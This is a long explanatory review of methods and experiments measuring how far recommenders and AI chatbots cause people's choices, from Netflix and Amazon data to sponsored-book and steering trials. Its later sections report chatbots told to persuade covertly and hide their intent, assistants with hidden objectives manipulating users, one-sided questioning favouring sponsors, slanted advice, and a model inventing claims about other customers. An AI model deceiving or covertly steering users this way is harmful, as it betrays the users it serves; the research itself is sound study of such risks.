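Combining a trial with records of what people do when free to choose can also narrow the range. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 16 out of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 out of 1,000 without it, so the trial alone shows only that the drug caused at least 12.5% of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and two die, while 1,000 refuse it and 28 die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients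 would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 deaths among patients who refused the drug account for that whole number, so the two patients who died after taking it would have survived without it, and the drug caused both deaths.

The same subtraction works for an assistant. Suppose half of users normally ask for a restaurant suggestion, and 40% of them book the restaurant, compared with 10% of those who don't ask. In a trial that shows or withholds the suggestion whether or not users ask, 24% of all users book when it is withheld. Users who don't normally ask account for 5 of those 24 percentage points, so those who do ask account for the other 19, which means 38% of them would book without the suggestion. The suggestion therefore raises bookings among people who ask by only 2 points, and if it puts nobody off booking, it causes 2/40, or 5%, of their bookings. This calculation needs both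 the records and the trial, and they must cover the same kind of users over the same kind of period.

### The persuasion rate in economics

Economists who study advertising and political campaigns often report a different fraction. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, use the persuasion rate, which estimates how many of the people who weren't already going to act changed their behaviour because of a message. If everyone in the treatment group gets the message and no one in the control group does:

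persuasion rate = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The caused share has the same uplift above the line but divides it by the people who accepted. The two fractions can rank suggestions in opposite orders:

| Suggestion | Uplift | Caused share if nobody is put off | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 6 points | 20% | 8% |
| Shampoo | 5 points | 5% | 50% |
| Games console | 40 points | 80% | 44% |

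The shampoo recommendation persuades more than half of the few shoppers who would not otherwise have bought shampoo, yet it causes only one in 19 of the purchases that follow it. A marketer who wants to know how convincing a message is might prefer the persuasion rate, but that rate doesn't measure what share of accepted suggestions the assistant caused.

In one of the survey's examples, the political scientist Harold Gosnell sent 3,000 American voters a card reminding them to register. Of these, 42% registered, compared with 33% of 2,700 voters who got no card. The persuasion rate is 9/67, or 13%. If the card put nobody off registering, it caused 9/42, or 21%, of the registrations among those who received it.

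When only some people receive the message, economists also divide by the difference between the groups in the share who received it. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group got one, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, object that this adjustment can mix two populations. Suppose a news channel becomes available in some towns and not others. Dividing by exposure estimates the effect on people who watch because the channel became available, but 1 − p₀ describes everybody. If these viewers are easier to persuade than most people, the result overstates the persuasion rate and can exceed 100%. A trial avoids this problem if everyone in one group sees the suggestion and no one in the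 other does. Even then, the formula is exact only if the suggestion doesn't put anyone off choosing what it recommends. Otherwise it gives a minimum for the persuasion rate, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) points out.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses "persuasion rate" more loosely, to mean the share of participants who chose a sponsored product. That is closer to an acceptance rate, and it would be about 20% if people chose at random.

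### How Netflix separated prediction from causation

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026, first released in 2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues tried to separate how well Netflix's recommendations predict viewers' choices from how much they cause them. They analysed what about 2 million American subscribers watched over five weeks, from a catalogue of roughly 7,000 films and series. All the researchers worked for Netflix as employees or contractors.

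Their model gives each title a score for each user on each day:

score = match with the user's tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends the title + chance

The user watches the title with the highest score, or watches nothing. The model estimates the user's tastes from past viewing, and the bonus depends on the title and on how prominently the homepage displays it. After fitting the model, the researchers could simulate each title's chance of being watched with and without a recommendation, both for an average user and for the users Netflix actually recommended it to.

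They then asked why users who get a recommendation watch the title so much more often than average users who don't. They split the gap into three parts:

| Part | What it measures | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Targeted users were likelier to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
| Exposure | The effect that recommending the title has on an average user | 6.8% |
| Targeting | The additional effect on targeted users, beyond the effect on an average user | 41.9% |

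Selection is prediction, because these users would have watched more of the title than other users even without the recommendation. Exposure and targeting together are the recommendation's causal effect on the users who received it, and make up 48.7% of the gap. Targeting also requires prediction, since Netflix has to find the people who will respond, but the extra viewing would not have happened without the recommendation.

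The paper doesn't report a caused share, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Recommending a title to an average user about triples the chance that they watch it. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000, the percentages imply approximately these numbers of viewers per 1,000 users:

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users Netflix targets | 16 | 30 |

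Among targeted users, 14 of the 30 viewers watch because of the recommendation, so the caused share is about 47% if the recommendation deters nobody from watching. Among average users, it is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Recommending titles at random would therefore have a higher caused share than Netflix's actual system but cause only a seventh as many views per recommendation. A low caused share can mean that a recommender has little influence or that it is good at finding people who already want what it recommends.

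The reliability of the split depends on the model's assumption that the remaining variation in who gets a recommendation is random after accounting for the user, the title and past viewing. Some of that variation is random, because Netflix deliberately experiments with its recommendations. But if the recommender uses information about users that the model lacks, the estimated causal effect will include some selection.

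The model also gives a title the same bonus for every user, as Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the targeting result follows from this assumption. As in the simple model of student reminders in the previous section, the bonus multiplies everyone's odds by roughly the same amount, so it adds few percentage points for users who were very unlikely to watch. The model will therefore nearly always show a stronger response among users who already like a title. It could represent the restaurant's regulars, who like it most and respond least, only if almost all of them were going to book anyway.

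To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, they made some kinds of titles more prominent on the homepage and others less so. The model's predictions of where viewing went when titles lost prominence had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results. This is good evidence that the model correctly predicts which titles substitute for each other. It is weaker evidence for the 48.7%, because the comparison used ratios, and a model that doubled the size of every change would have predicted the same ratios. More reassuringly, the researchers got similar bonuses when they estimated them directly from part of the randomised data.

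Even a correct caused share for each title would not give the share of all viewing that recommendations cause, because someone who isn't recommended one thriller may watch another. In the model, replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones reduces the chance that a user watches anything on a given day by only 16%. Users still get recommendations in that comparison, so it doesn't measure the effect of having none.

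Netflix's best-known figure is the share of viewing hours that its recommender "drives", which Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) put at about 80% in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. The figure counts all viewing that starts from a recommendation, including everything people would have searched for if it had not been on the homepage. The paper's experiment, with 8.5 million subscribers, doesn't test the 80%, because the control group kept an older version of the recommender. In that experiment, two months of improvements to the system raised viewing hours by 0.37%.

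## What can be learned without an experiment?

Outside researchers usually can't withhold an assistant's suggestions, and the company may never have tried. Those researchers can still look for cases in which people saw or missed a suggestion for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. Every method for finding such cases depends on an assumption about why people did or didn't see the suggestion, and if that assumption is wrong, more data won't correct the estimate of the suggestion's effect.

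### Sudden traffic to one product

A burst of visitors to a product's page can reveal how many clicks the recommendations there cause, provided the visitors have no unusual interest in the recommended products. Sharma and colleagues looked for such bursts in Amazon browsing logs from September 2013 to May 2014. Amazon's web addresses contained a code that showed whether someone had clicked on a recommendation or arrived directly, for example through search. Direct visits therefore served as a measure of demand for the recommended product. When they stayed flat during a burst, the researchers attributed the extra clicks to the recommendation:

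causal click rate = rise in recommendation clicks / rise in visits to the page

Suppose the page for a pair of gloves normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on a hat that Amazon recommends there. A television programme then features the gloves. Visits to the gloves' page rise to 1,100 and clicks on the hat rise to 42, while direct visits to the hat's page don't change. The 1,000 extra visitors make 30 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day. It may cause fewer, because the calculation applies the 3% rate to all 100 visitors, including those who would have found the hat without the recommendation.

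A day counted as a burst if a product's visits were at least five times its median, the previous day's figure and the average for the week before. The researchers found 4,774 bursts across 4,126 products. They then dropped cases in which direct visits to a recommended product had varied by more than 30% of the size of the burst, which left 4,314. The causal click rate was about 3%, which implies that recommendations caused at most about 25% of the clicks in the week before a burst. The other 75% or more would likely have happened anyway.

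Demand for a product can rise even when direct visits to its page stay flat. Some viewers of the television programme may have wanted a matching hat and clicked on the link instead of searching for one. The method would count their clicks as caused. This error overstates the caused share, so it doesn't undermine the claim of "at least 75%".

A more serious concern is that people who arrive in a burst may browse differently from ordinary shoppers. If they look at one product and leave, they click on few recommendations, and the estimate of the caused share is too low. Sharma and colleagues found that burst visitors were, if anything, more likely to have a history of browsing in the product's category, but someone can be interested in a category and still not want to look around. Requiring flat demand also favoured recommended products with few visitors, which lowered the estimate, though even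 the loosest version of the requirement gave a click rate of only about 4%.

The method also estimates the effect of one page's recommendations while the rest of the site stays the same. If Amazon removed all its recommendations, shoppers would probably search more, so the total effect should be smaller than the sum of the pages' separate effects. Applying the 25% to all visits that came through recommendations suggests that recommendations caused roughly 8% of visits to product pages. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a month-long randomised trial on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. The agreement is encouraging, but the trial used a different site and recommender.

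### Using ordinary fluctuations in demand

Bursts are rare, and they are more common for popular products and ebooks. In *Split-Door Criterion*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) used the same logs but also included quieter periods. Their method splits visits to a recommended product into recommendation clicks and direct visits. For example, if a cold spell makes people want both gloves and a recommended hat, direct visits to the hat should rise and fall with visits to the gloves. If the two vary independently, the researchers assume there is no shared cause and treat the ordinary click rate as causal.

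They tested this over 15-day periods by repeatedly replacing the real visit numbers for the gloves with random ones. A pair of products passed if at least 95% of the random versions showed as strong a link with direct visits to the hat as the real data did. This reverses the usual statistical test, which looks for evidence that a link exists.

Of more than 114,000 combinations of product pair and period, over 7,000 passed. Their click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% among all pairs, so nearly 75% of recommendation clicks would likely have happened anyway. This estimate ranged from 50% to 80% across product categories. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% allowed over 20,000 combinations to pass, but the researchers estimated that about a fifth of these would be invalid.

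The method assumes that anything which affects both visits to the gloves and clicks on the hat also affects direct visits to the hat. No test can confirm this. The assumption would fail if, for example, everyone who finished a novel and wanted the sequel returned to the novel's page to click on the sequel there, because their interest would never appear in direct visits. Sharma and colleagues think at least some would probably search for the sequel directly. They also added an artificial hidden cause to the data and found that the error was large only when that cause strongly affected both page visits and clicks.

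The 2.6% and the 9.6% are also hard to compare because they describe different pairs of products. The test removes pairs whose demand moves together, which are often the closest matches, such as gloves and hats. Recommending a close match may cause more clicks, as well as attract more clicks that would have happened anyway. So part of the gap could exist because the pairs that passed were less interesting to shoppers. The products that passed had almost the same mix of categories as Amazon's wider range, but this doesn't show that the pairings were typical.

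### Following people after a chatbot names a brand

Chatbot recommendations are harder to trace, because people usually read a brand name and search for it later instead of clicking on a link. Iannelli and Ai linked the conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the same people's web browsing. They compared what each person did in the week after a chatbot named a brand with what that person had done in earlier weeks:

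rise = share who acted in the week after the mention − average share in three earlier weeks

The earlier weeks started 14, 21 and 28 days before the mention. The main results cover people who had no recorded contact with the brand in the week before the conversation:

| Action within a week | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise | Rise after a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points | 1.8 points |
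| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |

Combining all mentions and all users gives rises of 2.08, 2.37 and 0.52 points. These figures are misleading because many mentions concern brands that people already use, as when a chatbot refers to "your Netflix download". Visits to the named brand's site were already 1.68 points above their usual level in the three days before a mention, so the conversation was often part of something the user was already doing. After adjusting for this earlier rise and for changes in visits to similar brands, only about 0.5 points of the 2.37-point rise in site visits remain. The 2.37 figure is close to the 2.4 points in the table only because including existing customers raises it and including passing mentions lowers it.

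Restricting the analysis to people without recent contact removes the earlier rise by definition, so the flat line before the recommendation is not evidence that these people lacked interest. A stricter version, which required 28 days without contact, has the same problem. It found larger rises of 5.4 points for searches and 4.5 for site visits, but all three comparison weeks fall within those 28 days, so the restriction sets the comparison rate to zero and every later search counts towards the rise.

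A more useful check compares brands the chatbot recommended with brands in the same category that it didn't name. Someone who is simply shopping for a running watch should look up both. After answers that recommended a brand, searches for that brand rose by 4.4 points, compared with 0.6 for unnamed brands. Site visits rose by 2.7 and 0.3 points. General interest in the category or a busy week online is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

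But the unnamed brands aren't a perfect control, because the chatbot chose which brands to name based on what the user said. Suppose someone says they run marathons and need a long battery life, so the chatbot recommends Garmin. They might have found Garmin within a day anyway, and would have been less likely to find a brand that suited them worse.

Iannelli and Ai found similar results among people with no recorded interest in the category during the previous week. When the chatbot recommended a brand that the user hadn't mentioned, searches still rose by 3.4 points. These checks make it less likely that people arrived with a brand in mind, but they can't exclude an intention that formed during the conversation. As Iannelli and Ai acknowledge, only a randomised design could do that. The panel also doesn't record purchases. Iannelli and Ai, whose employer sells this kind of measurement, don't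 disclose the panel's size.

Differences between users can easily be mistaken for effects of a chatbot. Searches rose by 6.6 points after ChatGPT's recommendations and by 1.5 points after Gemini's, but there was no significant difference among people who used both. ChatGPT's users were more active online in general, so the gap is little evidence of which chatbot is more persuasive.

In 2026, a problem with the rewards used to train ChatGPT led it to mention fantasy creatures in unrelated conversations. These mentions had nothing to do with what users wanted, which makes them similar to the bursts of traffic at Amazon. Iannelli and Ai only compared ChatGPT users with Gemini users, and found that ChatGPT users searched about 3.2 times as often for a creature ChatGPT had named. Comparing people who happened to get such a mention with people who didn't would have been a cleaner test of whether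 mentions cause searches.

### Randomness in a chatbot's own answers

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce one answer that names a restaurant and another that doesn't. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each such exchange as a "micro experiment" on one person. A company can use these experiments if it records the answer the user saw, another answer the chatbot could have given, and their relative probability.

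Suppose a chatbot drafts two answers for each of 1,000 users and shows one at random. Of these users, 200 are regulars at a particular restaurant. 80% of the regulars will book a table there whichever answer they see, compared with 10% of the other users. Both answers name the restaurant for 120 of the regulars, and neither names it for 640 of the others. For the remaining 240 users, only one answer names it.

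| Drafts that name the restaurant | Saw it named | Booked | Did not see it named | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 120 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 640 | 64 |
| All users | 240 | 136 | 760 | 104 |

Among all users, 57% of those who saw the restaurant's name booked it, compared with 14% of the rest. This suggests a large effect even though there is none. In the middle row, chance alone decided who saw the name, and the booking rate is 33% whether or not users saw it. By comparing users within that row, the analyst gets the right answer without knowing who the regulars are or modeling how the chatbot tailors its answers.

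The two kinds of answer are rarely equally likely, so the analyst has to divide each user's outcome by the probability of the kind of answer that user got, as in a holdout with unequal chances. If the company didn't record the probability, it can estimate that probability by rerunning the chatbot on the same prompt.

Using a fixed number of reruns gives weights that are too large on average. If the true probability is 25%, for example, estimates of 20% and 30% give weights of 5 and 3.3, which average more than the correct 4. Athey and colleagues instead rerun the prompt until the kind of answer the user got has appeared a set number of times, say five, which makes the weights correct on average. If this takes 20 runs, the weight is 20/5, or 4.

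The method assumes that the reruns have the same probabilities as the original conversation. This may be false if the company has since changed the model, its instructions or the setting that controls how random its answers are. We can partly test the assumption by checking whether, among prompts for which 70% of reruns name the restaurant, about 70% of users saw it named. Reruns are harder for many recommender systems, because companies update them often and may not keep old versions.

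Even when the assumption holds, the estimate covers only users for whom the assistant could have either made or omitted the suggestion. In the example, it provides no information about the 120 regulars for whom both drafts named the restaurant. As with a holdout, the estimate also depends on what users see in place of the suggestion, which here may be an answer that recommends a rival.

Answers that name the restaurant may also differ in other ways, such as being longer or more enthusiastic, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. This is fine for a company deciding whether its chatbot should give more answers of that kind, but less useful to someone who wants to know the effect of the name alone.

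Athey and colleagues illustrate the method with a mathematical model in which a system chooses appeals for loans. When the system selected appeals based on a hidden trait of the recipients, an ordinary regression gave biased results, while comparing appeals within pairs did not. The method seems promising for chatbots, but outsiders would need the companies' records and data on what users did next.

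### Checking adjusted comparisons against trials

The more common approach is to compare people who saw a suggestion with similar people who didn't. This assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who saw the suggestion would have been as likely to choose the option without it as those who didn't see it. The Netflix estimate in the previous section depends on a version of this assumption. Advertising researchers have tested the assumption using large randomised trials run by some platforms.

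In a Facebook trial, a random control group never sees the advertisement. In the other group, some people see it and some don't, perhaps because they rarely logged in or because another advertiser bid more. Researchers can ignore the control group, compare the people in the other group who saw the advertisement with those who didn't, as if there had been no trial, and then check the answer against the trial's result.

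Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compared estimates adjusted for users' recorded characteristics with the results of randomized experiments for 15 advertising campaigns from 2015. The adjusted estimates were usually too high but sometimes too low, and in half of the campaigns they were wrong by a factor of three. The researchers also calculated how informative a missing characteristic would have to be to correct the error. For some campaigns, it would have had to explain more than all the recorded characteristics combined.

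Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 trials and more than 5,000 characteristics per user. They tried matching, which compares users who were about equally likely to see the advertisement, and double machine learning, which predicts both who sees the advertisement and who responds. The table shows the median increase relative to what would have happened without the advertisement:

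| Outcome | Trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If an advertisement deters nobody from buying, a 5% increase in purchases means it caused 5 of every 105 purchases by people who saw it, or about 5%. The adjusted estimates would put the caused share at 19% or 39%. A company can't correct these estimates by dividing them all by the same number, because the size of the error varies between outcomes and methods. *Close Enough?* discloses that Moakler works for Facebook's parent company and that the other two researchers worked there part-time to get access to the data.

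Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advertisement. To correct for who sees an ad, an analyst would need to know the chance that the ad entered each auction, won and appeared on the screen. That chance depends on the information the system had about the user at that moment, and advertising platforms typically don't keep such detailed records. Double machine learning, like doubly robust methods, combines two sets of predictions, but here both lack the same information, so neither can make up for errors in the other.

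The adjusted comparisons were less inaccurate for campaigns that sought new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also more accurate when few people would have acted without the advertisement. This gives some reason to trust estimates for unfamiliar brands more than for familiar ones. Iannelli and Ai's main results exclude people with recent contact, but they had no trial to check those results against.

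eBay found even larger errors when it tested its advertisements on search engines. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe what happened when the company stopped paying for advertisements on searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes". On Microsoft's search engine, total clicks through to eBay fell by about 0.5%, compared with what other search engines would have predicted. This was equivalent to about 1.5% of the paid clicks, and could have been chance. Nearly everyone else used the free link to eBay in the ordinary results.

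In 68 of 210 American media regions, eBay stopped advertising for 60 days on Google searches that didn't include its name. It had been crediting advertisements with any purchase made within 24 hours of a click on one. Sales credited this way fell by more than 72% in those regions, but total sales barely changed. Blake and colleagues estimate that the advertisements added 0.66% to sales, too little to distinguish from zero.

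Before eBay's trial, comparing its sales with its advertising spending suggested a return of over 4,100%. Adjusting for differences between regions and dates lowered this to about 1,400%. The trial's estimate was −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. The estimates differed mainly because eBay paid for each click, so its spending rose whenever more people were already looking for something to buy.

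The advertisements brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the past year, but had no detectable effect on more frequent buyers, who accounted for most of the spending.

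## What have experiments with conversational assistants found?

Removing one restaurant from a chatbot's answer can change what it writes about the others, because the answer may compare them. An online shop, by contrast, can drop one product from a list and leave the rest of the page unchanged. The assistant may also have influenced the choice before naming anything. In a commentary for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes an assistant that asks whether the user prefers meat or fish, wants somewhere elegant or informal, and has a budget. The user's answers rule out most restaurants before the assistant suggests one, and withholding the suggestion wouldn't undo that.

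Experimenters have therefore randomised other parts of the conversation:

| What chance decides | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Which option the assistant favours | How far the assistant can steer people towards an option |
| How the assistant words a suggestion | Whether the wording matters when the option and the facts stay the same |
| What the assistant asks, or whether it asks anything | Whether questions affect the choice |
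| Whether people get any advice | What difference it makes to have an assistant |

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), an early example of the first approach, randomised which of two products a shopping assistant favoured. It estimates that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% didn't notice the steering. The purchase was hypothetical. The 36% figure compares steering towards one product with steering towards the other, so the effect relative to a neutral assistant was probably smaller.

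### Sponsoring books at random

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro offered a much larger choice of products. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models chosen at random (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2). Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got the five closest matches, and the software randomly marked one of them as sponsored.

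Suppose Maria asks a chatbot for a crime novel and takes the one it praises most. Normally, we couldn't tell whether the chatbot had anticipated her taste or changed her choice. But here the sponsored novel was picked at random from five, so on average it suited her no better than the other four. Even if the chatbot found five novels she would love, she would have only a 20% chance of picking the sponsored one without the promotion. If people choose sponsored books more than 20% of the time, the promotion must be the cause. Because this baseline is known in advance, the experiment doesn't need a control group that gets no suggestions.

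The experiment had five versions:

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
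| Concealed persuasion | Did the same, but told the chatbot to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With search placement, the rate of sponsored choices did not differ significantly from the 20% expected by chance, and moving the placement to a chatbot did not change the rate significantly. The rate rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the models to persuade. Promotion therefore caused at least 67% of the sponsored choices in that version, since (61.2 − 20)/61.2 is about 0.67. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

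The labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could be chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. The labelled and concealed versions also ran two weeks after the other three, with new participants, so comparisons between the two sets are not strictly randomised. That is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference between open and concealed persuasion, but it could explain the smaller difference between labelled and concealed persuasion. The effect of a label may also depend on what it discloses. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued for government policies. Telling people it was an AI had no detectable effect on persuasion, but disclosing its aim and instructions roughly halved the chatbot's persuasive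 effect.

A "Sponsored" label also doesn't show how the chatbot treats the other books. In the persuasion version, the models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They were 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to the other books, and 42 points more likely to give them perfunctory descriptions. Disparaging the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. But the researchers didn't randomise these tactics. An undecided reader might have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade, so this comparison, like one based on a company's log, can't establish that the tactics caused the choices.

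### Whether people noticed or changed their minds

After choosing, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the persuasion version, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the time.

The score may understate how much people noticed. In the labelled version, participants had read a warning and seen the labels, but the average score was only 35.1%. Some of them probably knew which books were sponsored but didn't think of the chatbot's enthusiasm as bias. People in the other versions may also have noticed the enthusiasm without thinking of it as bias.

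Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no detectable difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money. But about two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most seem to have cared little about their book in any version. Someone who cares little is probably easier to steer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about expensive purchases, such as a laptop.

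When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion version. It fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and by 1.2 with search placement, which could be chance. Because these are shares of all participants, a 5-point drop amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. Most of the others may have had little to regret, because every book the chatbot offered was among the closest matches to a search based on their request.

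### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

The 61.2% comes from models instructed to persuade, so it measures what they can do rather than what ordinary assistants do. Of the chatbot versions, chat placement is closer to ordinary use, and it raised sponsored choices by only about 7 points over the 20% baseline. Companies have a commercial reason to go further. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. But selling advertisements doesn't mean a company tells its assistant to persuade users.

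An assistant may not need detailed instructions to steer people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a trial with 233 participants, people who talked to assistants with hidden objectives moved their ratings towards harmful options. Giving the assistants established manipulation strategies did not increase this shift. However, the experimenters had given these assistants an objective that conflicted with the user's interests.

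Models without any such objective can also favour one side. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, including everyday ones such as which software framework to use for a project. Each model first had to pick a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user leaned one way and asked for help thinking the question through. The replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. The models differed a great deal. On public policy, for example, some mostly agreed with the user and others declined to reach a verdict. This is good evidence that ordinary advice can be slanted, but the study measured only what the models wrote, so the effect on people's choices is unknown.

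### Steering through questions

An assistant can favour a product through its questions even if the final recommendation is an honest response to the answers. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones, scored out of 10:

| | Feature the assistant doesn't ask about | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
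| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The assistant asks two shoppers whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both answer comfort. The first shopper gives 68% of the weight to a feature the assistant left out, 22% to comfort and 10% to battery life. The second shopper's weights for comfort and the omitted feature are swapped. A recommender that sees only this exchange picks product B for both. After a small deduction for price, the first shopper would value product A at 0.76 and B at 0.52, while the second would value A at 0.53 and B at 0.80. The recommendation therefore suits only the second shopper, even though the two conversations are identical. A transcript alone can't show whether the question helped the shopper or the sponsor.

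Li then tested 40 cases with simulated shoppers. One model asked a question, the shopper answered truthfully, and a second model recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored. After neutral questions, the second model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases. This rose to 70% when Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The change made the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. An AI judge checked 20 recommendations from this group and rated all of them consistent with the shopper's answer, although in five cases another option would have suited the shopper clearly better. The judge did flag the first model's question as one-sided when asked about it.

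The first model was also given a milder instruction, which mentioned only that the platform would benefit from one product and that the model should stay helpful. It still asked about both products' strengths in 39 of 40 cases. The test therefore shows that questions can steer a recommendation, but not that a commercial incentive leads models to ask such questions. All the cases followed the same simple pattern of two products with opposite strengths, and no people took part.

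In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. The researchers deliberately put errors in some of the replies, such as a two-week wait for a lock that the user needed within a week.

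| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Accepted a flawed reply unchanged | 52% | 39% |
| Average time spent reading the reply | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |

One explanation is that people who had answered questions felt understood and checked the reply less carefully. But the assistant also used their answers to tailor two of the reply's three parts. Without questions, each part matched the user's preference only by chance. Some of the extra acceptance may therefore have come from the assistant predicting better what people wanted. A reply that suits someone also takes less time to check. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking the same questions and ignoring the answers.

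The same problem affects a second comparison. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed reply if the flaw was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% if it was elsewhere. Flaws in the parts they had been asked about always came in a paragraph that matched their stated preference, which may have made those flaws easier to overlook or forgive.

### Changing only the wording

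*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, described in the first section, kept the options fixed and varied what a language model wrote about them. Participants said what they wanted in an instant coffee or a hotel, then saw four matching options under invented brand names. Two had a sustainable feature, such as recyclable packaging.

| Explanation of the sustainable options | Chose a sustainable option |
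|---|---|
| Left out the sustainable feature | 51% |
| Stated it plainly | 54% |
| Described its benefits, such as less landfill waste | 69% |
| Stated that other customers had chosen the product for it | 67% |

The last three versions also showed a sustainability badge, so the badge and the plain fact together made no detectable difference. The pattern was similar for coffee and hotels, although participants only said what they would choose.

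The model seems to have had no data for its statements about what other customers had done. The prompt gave it the user's preferences and the product's attributes, and the researchers fact-checked only the environmental claim. If so, that wording worked by telling people something untrue, and a company that used only accurate statements might see a smaller effect.

### Advice compared with no advice

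Some experiments vary whether people get an assistant at all. The largest effect comes from a trial at an international online retailer, reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 44,614 customers who had a question before buying. A random two-thirds could talk to a chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, mainly because more people bought something.

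That figure compares a chatbot with an apology, which may itself have put some customers off. It also reflects everything the chatbot did, including answering questions about products customers had already chosen. Fang and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect came from information and how much from persuasion, but they found no sign that returns increased or ratings fell, which is some evidence that customers didn't regret the extra purchases. In the retailer's other trials, AI raised sales by about 2–3% when it refined searches or wrote product descriptions, and had no detectable effect in advertising. The systems date from 2023 and 2024. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two consulted for it.

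In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that advice made no detectable difference to donations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They chose to give £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. Participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice, so people's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to its effect on their choices.

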